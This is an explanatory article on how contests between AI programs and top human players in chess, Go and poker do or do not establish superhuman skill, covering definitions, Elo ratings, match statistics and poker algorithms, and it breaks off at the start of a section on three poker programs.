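# Contests between AI and top humans as tests of superhuman skill

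## What superhuman means and what a contest is meant to show

Contests between artificial intelligence (AI) programs and leading human players are the usual evidence that a machine has overtaken people at a skill, and a program that wins is usually called "superhuman". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, and AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat a top professional at the board game Go in 2016. Developers have since tested programs against people in poker, video games, the negotiation game Diplomacy, formal debate, mathematical olympiads and programming contests.

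Calling a machine "superhuman" compares it with people in general, but a contest result only shows what happened between particular contestants on particular days. Using such a result to support the claim takes several assumptions, and how strong they must be depends on which of at least four meanings of "superhuman" the speaker intends.

### Four senses of the word

In the loosest sense of the word, a superhuman program is better than a typical expert but may still lose to the best people. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in 1992, roughly fits this sense. According to Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, it surpassed the average human player but remained inferior to the best ones. Hardly anyone would call it superhuman today, but people still use the loose sense when they compare a machine with "human performance"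 and take that to be the average of some group of professionals.

Most researchers who write about games use "superhuman" in a stronger sense, to mean that a program is reliably better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. "Reliably" refers to the long run, so a champion may win an occasional game. The humans are also assumed to play as they would against each other. The Go program KataGo meets this definition. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that it is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines a few thousand positions per move.

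A stronger claim is that no human could beat the program, however well prepared. Preparation can include anything the rules of the game allow. A challenger might study thousands of the program's games, test ideas on their own copy for months, or play moves that would be foolish against a person but confuse this program. KataGo is not superhuman in this sense, since Wang and colleagues found a strategy that human experts could learn and use to beat it consistently.

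The last sense is perfect play, which means always getting at least the best result that the rules allow a player to force against any opponent. The standard example is checkers, which Jonathan Schaeffer and his co-workers showed in 2007 to be a draw when both sides play perfectly. Ismail thinks chess and Go are unlikely to be solved this way soon, and the size of the games explains why (Go has about 10^172 possible positions). Knowing the result also doesn't mean knowing how to get it. In Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, a short argument proves that the first player has a winning strategy but doesn't show what it is.

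These four meanings don't quite form a scale on which each includes the ones below it. Nim has a solution simple enough for a person to learn, and any careful adult can draw every game of tic-tac-toe. A program that plays these games perfectly is unbeatable but no better than the best humans, who also play them perfectly. A perfect checkers program might likewise draw game after game with a champion whom a slightly riskier program would have beaten, because perfect play at checkers guarantees only a draw.

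### How published definitions use it

For such claims, researchers most often cite the "Levels of AGI" scale, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, a group largely at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Position* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale grades a system's performance and, separately, its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. The performance grades above the lowest compare the system with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing would count only people literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those people, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans.

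Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Exceptional. They reserve Superhuman for AlphaZero (DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi), the chess engine Stockfish, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. So beating the reigning world champion in a match did not by itself earn Deep Blue the top grade. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and others place the same systems differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists AlphaGo beside AlphaFold as superhuman in a single domain. That paper focuses on breadth, and counts a system as artificial superintelligence only if it has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest, which a program that plays one game does not.

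Some uses of "superhuman" involve no comparison with the best humans. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey, calls its middle level "Superhuman AGI" and defines it by the ability to fully replace people in real-world tasks, without human intervention. A machine could meet that definition by being adequate, cheap and tireless, so a contest against a champion would give little evidence of whether it does.

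Percentiles are also difficult to use in practice because someone has to measure how well people perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels of AGI, argues that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Games and competitions are important evidence largely because their skilled competitors have already been ranked.

Ismail, a political economist at King's College London, defines a superhuman machine without percentiles, in the language of game theory. He starts from a contest in which the human and the machine play a game twice, swapping sides, and repeat the pair any number of times. One player outperforms the other if it has a strategy that gives it a strictly higher expected payoff than its opponent however often they repeat the contest. A machine is then superhuman if three conditions hold:

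1. there is some game in which it outperforms the human;
2. there is no game in which the human outperforms it;
3. in every game there is some way for the human to play that leaves the machine with at least the average payoff human players get from that game.

The third condition matters only in games where both sides can gain. Without it, a machine could stay ahead by ruining both its opponent and itself. The second condition covers every game, so the definition describes a general machine, and a Go program could not meet it. Applied to a single game, the definition comes close to claiming that no human, however prepared, comes out ahead in the long run.

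Ismail then argues that no machine can meet his definition if the human knows the machine's strategy, responds to it as well as possible, and cannot be perfectly predicted. His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping or continuing while a pot of money grows, and whoever stops takes the larger share. A machine that stops at once violates the third condition because it earns less than ordinary people, who tend to let the pot grow in experiments. A machine that lets the pot grow violates the second because an opponent who knows its plan can choose when to stop and take more. The argument depends on a game where both players can gain by cooperating. In chess or Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player could publish its whole strategy and still not lose a pair of games with sides swapped.

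### Matches and set-problem competitions

Claims of superhuman skill come from two kinds of event. In a match, the machine plays directly against human opponents, as Deep Blue did. In a set-problem competition, such as a mathematical olympiad or a programming contest, all entrants attempt the same problems and the organisers rank them by score.

In direct play, each side can respond to the other. A human who loses the first game can change openings for the second, try something strange, or aim for positions that seem to trouble the machine. The result also depends on the opponent, so a win shows that the machine was better than this opponent but not how well it would do against others.

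In a set-problem competition, entrants cannot affect each other's answers, so the machine can take the same problems in another place and at another time. One sitting compares it with the whole field, which may be hundreds of people, and the difficulty of the problems it solved does not depend on who else entered. However, the score has a maximum, so if the machine and five teenagers all get full marks, the competition cannot show which is better. The setters also choose problems to spread out human entrants, and usually nobody is trying to find the problems this particular machine gets wrong.

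### How game programs choose a move

Evaluation is one of three ingredients that most of the strong programs in this history share. It is a number that estimates how good a position is for one side. Chess programmers could write much of the evaluation by hand, giving points for pieces and for a safe king. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn their evaluation, first from databases of human games (AlphaGo) and then from games against themselves (its successor AlphaGo Zero).

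Tree search means looking ahead through a branching tree of possible moves and replies. The program scores positions along the branches, then uses those scores to choose a move, assuming that each side will play what is best for itself. Better evaluation can partly make up for less search, and vice versa. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that it searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, nearly 900 times fewer than Stockfish's 70 million. According to the paper, AlphaZero was still the stronger player because it evaluated each position better.

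KataGo has the same general design. For any position, its neural network produces a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is the estimated chance of winning. The search uses both to decide which branch to extend next, adding one position at a time. Go researchers count the positions examined for one move in "visits", and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues rate the strongest KataGo network of the time as comparable to a top-100 European player without search, and as much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. A claim that KataGo is superhuman is therefore incomplete without the number of visits.

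The third ingredient is self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network's value to better predict who won, and its policy to favour the moves the search ranked higher. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are normally better than the network's first guess. Learning from those choices improves the network's guesses, which improves the next search, and this repeats over a very large number of games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way with a single design.

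There is a theoretical reason to hope that self-play produces a player with no weaknesses. Idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium player has zero exploitability, meaning that even the best counter-strategy wins no more against it than an equilibrium strategy would. Actual training only approximates the ideal, and Wang and colleagues point out that it may fail to converge in games with a rock-paper-scissors structure. They add that easily found weaknesses tend to come up during self-play, so the program learns to avoid them.

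### Elo ratings

Strength in chess and Go has a common unit, the Elo rating. It is a number for each player, estimated from results, such that the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players. If one player leads by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32 and the expected score about 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games.

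The formula assumes that when rating leads add up, the ratios of expected scores multiply. For a lead of d points, the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker's is 10^(d/400). If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, each should outscore the next by about 3.16 to 1, and A should outscore C by 10 to 1, even if they have never met. This assumption lets researchers place a machine on the human scale without playing it against humans. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) rated modified Go programs by playing them against ordinary KataGo networks, then tied the results to an earlier estimate of where one weak KataGo setting stood on a public ranking of professionals. One program was rated 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with twice as many. The paper calls the higher figure superhuman, meaning that the estimated rating is above the top human's. By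 the formula, the 111-point difference between the two settings gives the stronger one an expected score of about 0.65.

Chaining results like this breaks down when they are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no set of ratings can place every player above the one they beat. The program that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo is part of such a circle, since it loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

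### From a win to "superhuman"

The argument that a contest is meant to support can now be put in full. A machine outscored certain humans in a certain contest, and therefore it is superhuman at the skill. The inference needs five assumptions:

1. The result was not luck.
2. The conditions were equal.
3. The result would hold against any other human, including one who looks for weaknesses.
4. The humans beaten were the best at the skill.
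5. The contest measures the skill named in the claim.

Whether luck can be ruled out depends on how many games or problems there were and how much chance each involved. Ismail suggests that 20 games may be enough to identify the better player in a world chess championship, and that backgammon, which uses dice, needs more.

Equal conditions cover anything besides skill that could favor one side, such as time, hardware, reference material and knowledge of the opponent's past play. What counts as equal is partly a choice. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a fair comparison should let the humans use tools, including AI tools, and expect the answer to depend on the task.

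The assumption about other humans covers both strong players who play normally and players who have studied the machine in order to beat it. A set-problem competition has no opponents in this sense, so the corresponding assumption is that the machine would do as well on a different set of problems, including one composed to make it fail.

Whether a contest tested the best humans depends on who entered. In an established game with many professionals, titles and ratings show whether the best players took part, but in other fields the most skilled people may never enter a contest.

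How well a contest supports a claim of superhuman skill depends on how the claim is worded. "Superhuman at Go at this time limit" goes little beyond what the contest tested, whereas "superhuman at mathematics", based on an olympiad, goes far beyond it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about claims to have built AGI, noting that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim chooses the set.

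Weaker claims don't have to meet all five requirements. The claim that a program is better than a typical expert doesn't require the human players to be the best, and a claim about ordinary play doesn't require an opponent who looks for weaknesses. The claim that no human could win, however well prepared, requires all five in full. Contests can't establish that a program plays perfectly, because it could beat imperfect opponents while playing imperfectly itself. Establishing that takes a proof like the one for checkers.

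## How much a short match proves: chess in 1997 and Go in 2016

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so "luck" has a narrower meaning in them than in backgammon. A player's strength is an average over many games, and in any single game a strong player may misread a position, run short of time, or walk into an opening the opponent knows well. Such accidents tend to even out over a hundred games, but one can decide a match of five or six. The two best-known results in game-playing AI, Deep Blue's win over Kasparov and AlphaGo's over Lee Sedol, both come from matches of that length.

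### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue relied on speed. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives 200 million positions a second for the 1997 machine and about two a second for Kasparov. The players had two hours for 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move, in which Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion positions. Its search dropped a move once it found a reply that made the move worse than one it had already examined, so it could skip most of the tree. IBM's programmers wrote the function that evaluated positions largely by hand. For the opening, the machine had a "book" of prepared moves and, as a backup, an "extended book" that scored moves using 700,000 grandmaster games.

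Kasparov won the first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first a computer had won against a reigning world champion under tournament conditions, but Kasparov then won three of the next five and drew the other two. His margin was partly accidental. A configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book in game 2, and in game 5 the IBM team declined Kasparov's offer of a draw after move 23 and went on to lose. Game 6 was more one-sided. Kasparov kept the play slow and aimed for advantages too many moves ahead for Deep Blue's search to find, and by the end its pieces were stuck in a corner with no useful moves.

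IBM upgraded Deep Blue for the rematch in New York in May 1997, and it won 3.5–2.5. Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay instead of taking a chance to win two pawns. Kasparov thought the choice too subtle for a computer and accused IBM of using human help. He had resigned that game in a position where he could have forced a draw by checking the white king indefinitely, as his friends told him the next morning. Deep Blue had allowed the draw with a mistaken king move just before the end.

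Games 3, 4 and 5 were draws, though Kasparov had the better position in all three. He ran short of time in game 4, and analysts later found a win he had missed in game 5. In game 6 he chose a dubious line of the Caro–Kann Defence that allows White to sacrifice a knight. Chess players already knew that the sacrifice refuted the line, but Kasparov thought a computer would not give up a piece unless it could calculate a concrete gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

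So only three of the six games had a winner, and Deep Blue won two of them. If two equal players share three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two, which means that an opponent exactly as good as Kasparov would have matched Deep Blue's result in about one such match out of two. The score also converts into a rating lead. Deep Blue took a share E = 3.5/6, or about 0.583, of the points, and solving the Elo formula for the lead d gives

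d = 400 · log10(E / (1 − E)) = 400 · log10(1.4) ≈ 58 points.

A lead of 58 rating points is small, and six games give only a very rough estimate of it. A rough 95% interval for Deep Blue's score, based on the spread of the six results, runs from 19% to 98% of the points, or from about 250 rating points below Kasparov to more than 650 above him. If Deep Blue's true lead was 58 rating points and draws stayed as frequent as they were in 1997, the two would have had to play about 80 games for the interval to exclude equal strength. That is four times the 20 games that Ismail suggests may be enough for a world chess championship.

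Small changes would have reversed the outcome. If Kasparov had found the draw in game 2, with everything else the same, the match would have ended 3–3, and if he had also found the win in game 5, he would have won 3.5–2.5. His mistakes do count against him, since avoiding them is part of being strong. But whether a mistake falls in one match or the next is a matter of chance, and he and Deep Blue never played a third match. Over the twelve games of their 1996 and 1997 matches, Kasparov scored 6.5 and Deep Blue 5.5.

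### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Fan was a 2 dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9. Five months later, in Seoul, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a 9 dan with 18 international titles.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes the version of AlphaGo that played Lee. It had two neural networks. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it through self-play. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner from a given position, using the results of fast games that AlphaGo had played against itself. During a game, the program ran its tree search on 48 of Google's specialised chips spread over many machines. It judged a new position by combining the value network's estimate with the results of "rollouts", in which a simpler and faster policy played the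 game out to the end.

At every position in the tree, the search follows the move a for which this sum is highest:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives that move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. (Silver and colleagues state the rule for the later AlphaGo Zero and call the earlier one almost identical.) The second term is a bonus for moves that look natural and that the search has not yet tried much. When two moves have the same Q, the search tries them roughly in proportion to P. A move with a probability of one in 10,000 is then tried about a thousandth as often as a move with a probability of one in ten, unless its few tries turn out very well.

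AlphaGo won the first three games, clinching the match, then lost the fourth and won the fifth. Each game ended when the loser resigned. Move 37 of game 2 became famous. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals usually stay on the third or fourth. Commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind later said that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search gave high scores to the positions that followed.

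In game 4 Lee took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, so he had to break in there to have any chance. On move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. By DeepMind's account, the policy network had given this move a probability of roughly one in 10,000, so the search had probably explored it very little. AlphaGo replied badly. Its estimated chance of winning was still around 70% on move 79 and collapsed only at about move 87, by which time the position was lost. Professionals later found a reply to move 78 that would have defended against it. Lee won the game with this strong and unlikely move, but he could not do the same in game 5.

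AlphaGo's 4–1 score is, on its own, weak evidence that it was the stronger player. Five games between equal players have 32 possible sequences of results, all equally likely. A given player wins exactly four games in five of those sequences and all five games in one, so an equal player would do at least as well as AlphaGo with probability 6/32, or about 19%. That is well above the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use to rule out chance.

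A confidence interval is the range of true win rates under which the result would not have been too surprising. The usual exact method for a 95% interval sets each end at the win rate where a result at least that extreme would happen in only 2.5% of matches. For AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee, the interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. A program that beat Lee in only 28% of games would still win at least four games out of five in one match in 40, and a program that beat him in 99.5% of games would lose at least one game out of five just as often. AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 rating points weaker than Lee to more than 900 points stronger.

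The match is still evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. Someone who began by treating every win rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely would put the probability of that at 57/64, about 89%, after seeing the result. But "superhuman" usually means reliably better, and the match could not show whether AlphaGo would win 60% of its games against Lee or 99%.

The arithmetic also assumes that AlphaGo had the same chance of winning every game and that no game affected the next. Neither assumption holds exactly, because Lee learned about his opponent as the match went on, and a player who has already lost the match may play more freely. Five games are too few to estimate the size of these effects.

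### Sixty wins in a row

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an account called first Magister and then Master played top professionals on online Go servers and won 60 games without a loss. DeepMind then revealed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. Fortune (2017) described the games as unofficial and reported that Ke Jie, the reigning world champion, was among the players who lost.

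A player equal to its opponents would win 60 games out of 60 about once in a billion billion attempts. The 95% interval for Master's win rate starts at about 94%, because a player with that win rate would win 60 straight games about 2.5% of the time. A 94% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 480 rating points. The table applies the same calculations to AlphaGo's other results against people.

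| Opponent | Result for AlphaGo | Chance that an equal player does as well | 95% interval for AlphaGo's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | 3% | 48% to 100% |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 19% | 28% to 99.5% |
| Professionals online, 2016–17 | 60–0 | about 1 in 10^18 | 94% to 100% |
| Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 | 12.5% | 29% to 100% |

The 60 games rule out luck but leave other doubts. Most of them were played fast, which probably helps a machine more than a person. The opponents did not know at first what they were facing, so few can have prepared. The 94% figure is an average over the people who happened to play that week, so it may not hold against someone who had spent months looking for a weakness.

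Ke Jie did know what he was facing when he played a formal match in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He had been the top-ranked player since late 2014, while Lee was a great champion but not top-ranked in 2016. Ke lost all three games, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. That margin does not mean the game was nearly even, because AlphaGo's training rewarded winning regardless of the number of points. Three games prove little on their own, as the table shows. But DeepMind (2017) identifies the version that beat Ke as Master, so the match adds to that version's 60 earlier games, which lacked long time limits and informed opponents. Scientific American wrote in October 2017 that AlphaGo had ended 2,500 years of human supremacy at Go, and dated the change to that year and to the 3–0 win over the world's top player.

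### Evidence beyond the score

Many observers had already concluded right after the 1997 and 2016 matches that machines were overtaking people, though the scores were not enough to show it. They were right, if some years early in chess, but most of the evidence for their conclusion comes from outside the two matches.

The moves themselves are one source of evidence. A game has only one result but usually contains dozens of decisions by each side, and an expert who replays it can see whether the winner outplayed the loser or won only because of a blunder. AlphaGo looked like the stronger player in its first three wins over Lee, which is better evidence than the score alone. But human experts become unreliable judges where the machine is better than they are, as they did with move 37.

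Experiments with AlphaGo Zero showed that agreement with the best human players had stopped being a good measure of strength in Go. Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to copy human players and one, AlphaGo Zero, through self-play alone. The network that copied people predicted professionals' moves better, matching 54% of them against AlphaGo Zero's 49%. But when both used the same search, AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. It also came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known.

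Analysis with stronger chess programs has since found weaknesses in both sides' play in the 1997 match, including chances that Kasparov missed. Kasparov said in 2016, after reviewing the games for a book, that he had come to think less of both his own play and Deep Blue's. Judged by the quality of its moves, Deep Blue was roughly level with a champion who played below his best. Morris and colleagues' decision to rate it "Exceptional" and not "Superhuman" fits this evidence well.

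Later chess matches left the question open for several years. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion, drew 4–4 with the commercial program Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He won two games by playing conservatively for advantages that lay beyond the program's search, then lost one to a blunder and another after a risky sacrifice. Kasparov also drew two matches against other programs in 2003. In 2005, however, a machine called Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5, and in 2006 a newer Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary commercial computer, beat Kramnik 4–2 with two wins and four draws.

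Like Kasparov's defeat, Kramnik's is weak evidence on its own. A program equal to Kramnik would win both of two decisive games a quarter of the time, and in one of his two losses Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move. The case for the machines rests on the trend across the whole series of matches, in which programs went from losing in 1996 to drawing and then winning, on cheaper and cheaper hardware. After 2006 nobody staged another major match on level terms, and before long a program on a phone could beat the strongest players.

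Later games between programs add to the evidence from the Seoul match. Silver and colleagues matched AlphaGo Zero against the exact version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, under the Seoul time limits of two hours each, then three overtime periods of a minute. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, which puts the lower 95% bound on its win rate at about 96%, equivalent to a lead of about 570 rating points. On the least favourable reading of the Seoul match, Lee was unlucky and AlphaGo would have beaten him only 28% of the time, making it about 160 points weaker than he was. Even then, by the end of 2017 AlphaGo Zero would have been about 410 points ahead of him and would have won about 91% of their games. This calculation assumes that rating leads add up, which fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. DeepMind also never tested AlphaGo Zero in a public match against people.

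### Ratings from separate pools

Programs can play each other thousands of times, so ratings among them have very little noise. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858, and the Elo formula gives a player with that 327-point lead an expected score of 87%. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 match games, close to the prediction, even though the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours a side.

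*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, compares the rating of 2024's best chess engine, 3,643, with the highest any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The 761-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 98.8%. The paper calls this a win rate, but a draw counts as half a win in the Elo system, so an engine that won 976 of 1,000 games and drew the other 24 would also score 98.8%.

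Carlsen earned his rating against people, while the engine's comes from CCRL, which rates chess programs by their games against each other. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine on the list would not change the predictions for games between engines, but it would make every engine look 300 points better against Carlsen. Only games between people and engines can show how the two scales line up. Few such games have taken place under normal conditions since 2006, and the programs that played them were far weaker than today's engines.

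Ratings within a family of programs can also exaggerate improvement, because a new version may beat its predecessor by exploiting habits the two share and gain fewer points against anyone else. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's ratings would have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias" if they had not included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to people. But this brings back the uncertainty of a short match, because every AlphaGo version's rating relative to humans then depends partly on Lee's five games, with their interval of more than a thousand points.

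For chess, the gap is large enough to make up for much of this uncertainty. If the engine list ran 200 points too high relative to the human list, the engine's expected score against Carlsen would fall from 98.8% to 96%. If it ran 400 points too high, the score would fall to 89%. The decimal place in Shah and colleagues' estimate therefore means little, but the engine list would have to run 761 points too high for Carlsen's expected score to reach 50%.

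## Poker, where luck and hidden cards blur the result

Unlike chess and Go, poker uses a shuffled deck, so a weak player can beat a strong one by getting better cards. It also hides some of the cards from each player. Researchers have mostly worked on Texas hold'em, in which each player receives two private cards and five shared cards then appear face up in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the chips already bet), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (increase the bet). If everyone else folds, the remaining player wins the chips. Otherwise, the best five-card combination wins.

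In no-limit poker, players may bet any amount up to all their chips, and in heads-up poker, only two people play. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, about as many as Go.

### How many hands a test needs

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable edge. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb per hand.

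Single hands vary far more than that. Over the 44,852 hands that the program DeepStack played against professionals, the 95% interval for its average winnings per hand extended 220 mbb on each side. An interval that wide after so many hands means that the result of one hand typically lies about 24 big blinds from the average. A sizable edge is about 1/480 of that swing. In the 1997 chess match, Deep Blue's edge per game was between a fifth and a quarter of the typical swing in a game.

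The interval narrows with the square root of the number of hands. For an edge of 50 mbb, the number of hands needed before the interval excludes zero is about

n = 44,852 × (220 / 50)² ≈ 870,000.

DeepStack and its opponents together spent about 45 seconds thinking per hand, so one person playing one hand at a time would need nearly 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Even then, the better player's win would be statistically significant only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes twice as many hands. Smaller stacks of chips and calmer play reduce the spread. In simulated games with half as many chips, *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a spread of about 13 big blinds, which lowers the estimate to 260,000 hands.

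In 2015 four professionals beat a program called Claudico by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. Poker players regard that as a huge margin, yet Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Any way of playing against such an opponent wins as often as it loses on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

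Any other mixture is exploitable. Suppose someone throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best counter-strategy is to throw paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The average gain of 0.25 per round is the mixture's exploitability. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1. A match may not reveal how exploitable a player is. Moravčík and colleagues point out that a player who almost always throws rock ties with an equilibrium player, even though the rock player is easy to beat and the equilibrium player is impossible to beat.

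In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. Suppose Ann plays her part of an equilibrium. By definition, Bob can do no better against her than by playing his own equilibrium strategy, and since his loss is her gain, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. In poker, the order of betting gives one seat an advantage, but if the players swap seats after each hand, the equilibrium payoffs of the two seats cancel. Ann then at least breaks even in the long run, even if Bob has studied her entire strategy, as long as he can't see her cards or predict her random choices.

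A player who follows an equilibrium strategy may only break even, as happens on average in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, though, an opponent who makes real mistakes against an equilibrium player loses chips on average.

The guarantee disappears with a third player, because what Bob gives up may go to Carol instead of Ann. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays one chip to each of the others. All three choosing heads is an equilibrium, since whoever switches alone loses two chips, and so is all three choosing tails. If Ann plays heads while Bob and Carol play tails, she loses two chips every round even though she is playing an equilibrium strategy.

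Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and try to be as far as possible from one another. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player picks an equilibrium independently, they are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats strong players in practice, rather than one that plays an equilibrium. Such a program has no theoretical guarantee against losing, so it has to be judged by its results.

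### Building a strategy from regret

The strongest poker programs of the period computed their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. The basic calculation is easiest to follow in rock-paper-scissors.

A program learning rock-paper-scissors starts by throwing each shape a third of the time, and its opponent, a copy of itself, throws rock. Against rock, paper would have scored 1, rock 0 and scissors −1, while the program's mixture scored 0 on average. The regret for each shape is what it would have scored minus what the mixture scored, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. The program now chooses shapes in proportion to their positive regrets, so it always throws paper. The copy throws scissors, and the program scores −1. Rock would have scored 1, scissors 0 and paper −1, so the program adds 2 to the regret for rock, 1 to scissors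 and nothing to paper. The totals are now 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so in the next round it throws rock two times in three and paper one time in three.

The mixture keeps changing, but its average over all rounds approaches a third each. The procedure guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero, meaning that in hindsight no fixed choice would have done noticeably better against the opponent's actual play. When this holds for both players, neither can gain much by switching from their average strategy, so the two averages are close to a Nash equilibrium.

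In poker the program keeps a regret for every action at every decision point and repeats these steps:

1. It simulates a hand between copies of its current strategy, which is random at the start.
2. For one of the players, it goes back through each decision and plays out the actions that player did not take. It can do this because it has the strategies of all the players.
3. It adds to each action's regret the difference between what that action would have earned and what the current strategy earns on average.
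4. It raises the probability of actions with high regret, and then does the same for another player.

No computer can store regrets for 10^160 decision points, so programmers shrink the game by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only certain bet sizes, a simplification called abstraction. The result is a rough strategy for the whole game. Brown and Sandholm call this a blueprint in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). Computing the blueprint for their six-player program Pluribus took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

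The best programs then refine the blueprint during play, but the tree search that works in chess fails when information is hidden. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will reply with the equilibrium mixture calculates that all three shapes are worth zero. It could therefore always throw rock, and an opponent who noticed would always throw paper. Brown and Sandholm's two-player program Libratus solves the rest of the hand in more detail during play, under the constraint that no holding may become more valuable to the opponent than under the blueprint, except hands the opponent could only hold after an earlier mistake. In one simplified version of poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, solving the end of the hand this way cut exploitability from 41 to 10 mbb per hand, while solving it without the constraint raised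 exploitability to 397.

### Taking the luck out of the score

One way to overcome luck is to play hundreds of thousands of hands. Another is to estimate how lucky each side was and subtract that from the result, as Burch and colleagues do with AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool). This method requires the program's strategy and a rough estimate of each situation's value.

Suppose the program can expect to win 2 big blinds from a hand, averaged over every card that might come next. A good card then raises the estimate to 9. AIVAT subtracts the difference of 7 from the final score, so if the program wins 10 big blinds, it gets credit for 3. After an unlucky card, AIVAT adds the drop in the estimate to the score.

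These corrections average zero because each possible card is weighted by its true probability. This holds even if the estimates are poor, though poor estimates remove less of the luck. The corrected score therefore has the same long-run average as the chip count, and a player can't look better by playing to suit the method. AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because their probabilities are also known. It also averages over all the hands the program could have held, weighting each by how likely the program was to play it as it did. It can do this because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whichever hand it held.

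These corrections can't be applied to the human's choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. Even so, in Burch and colleagues' simulations, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of no-limit results by 68%, enough to reach the same conclusion with a tenth of the hands.

### Three programs against professionals

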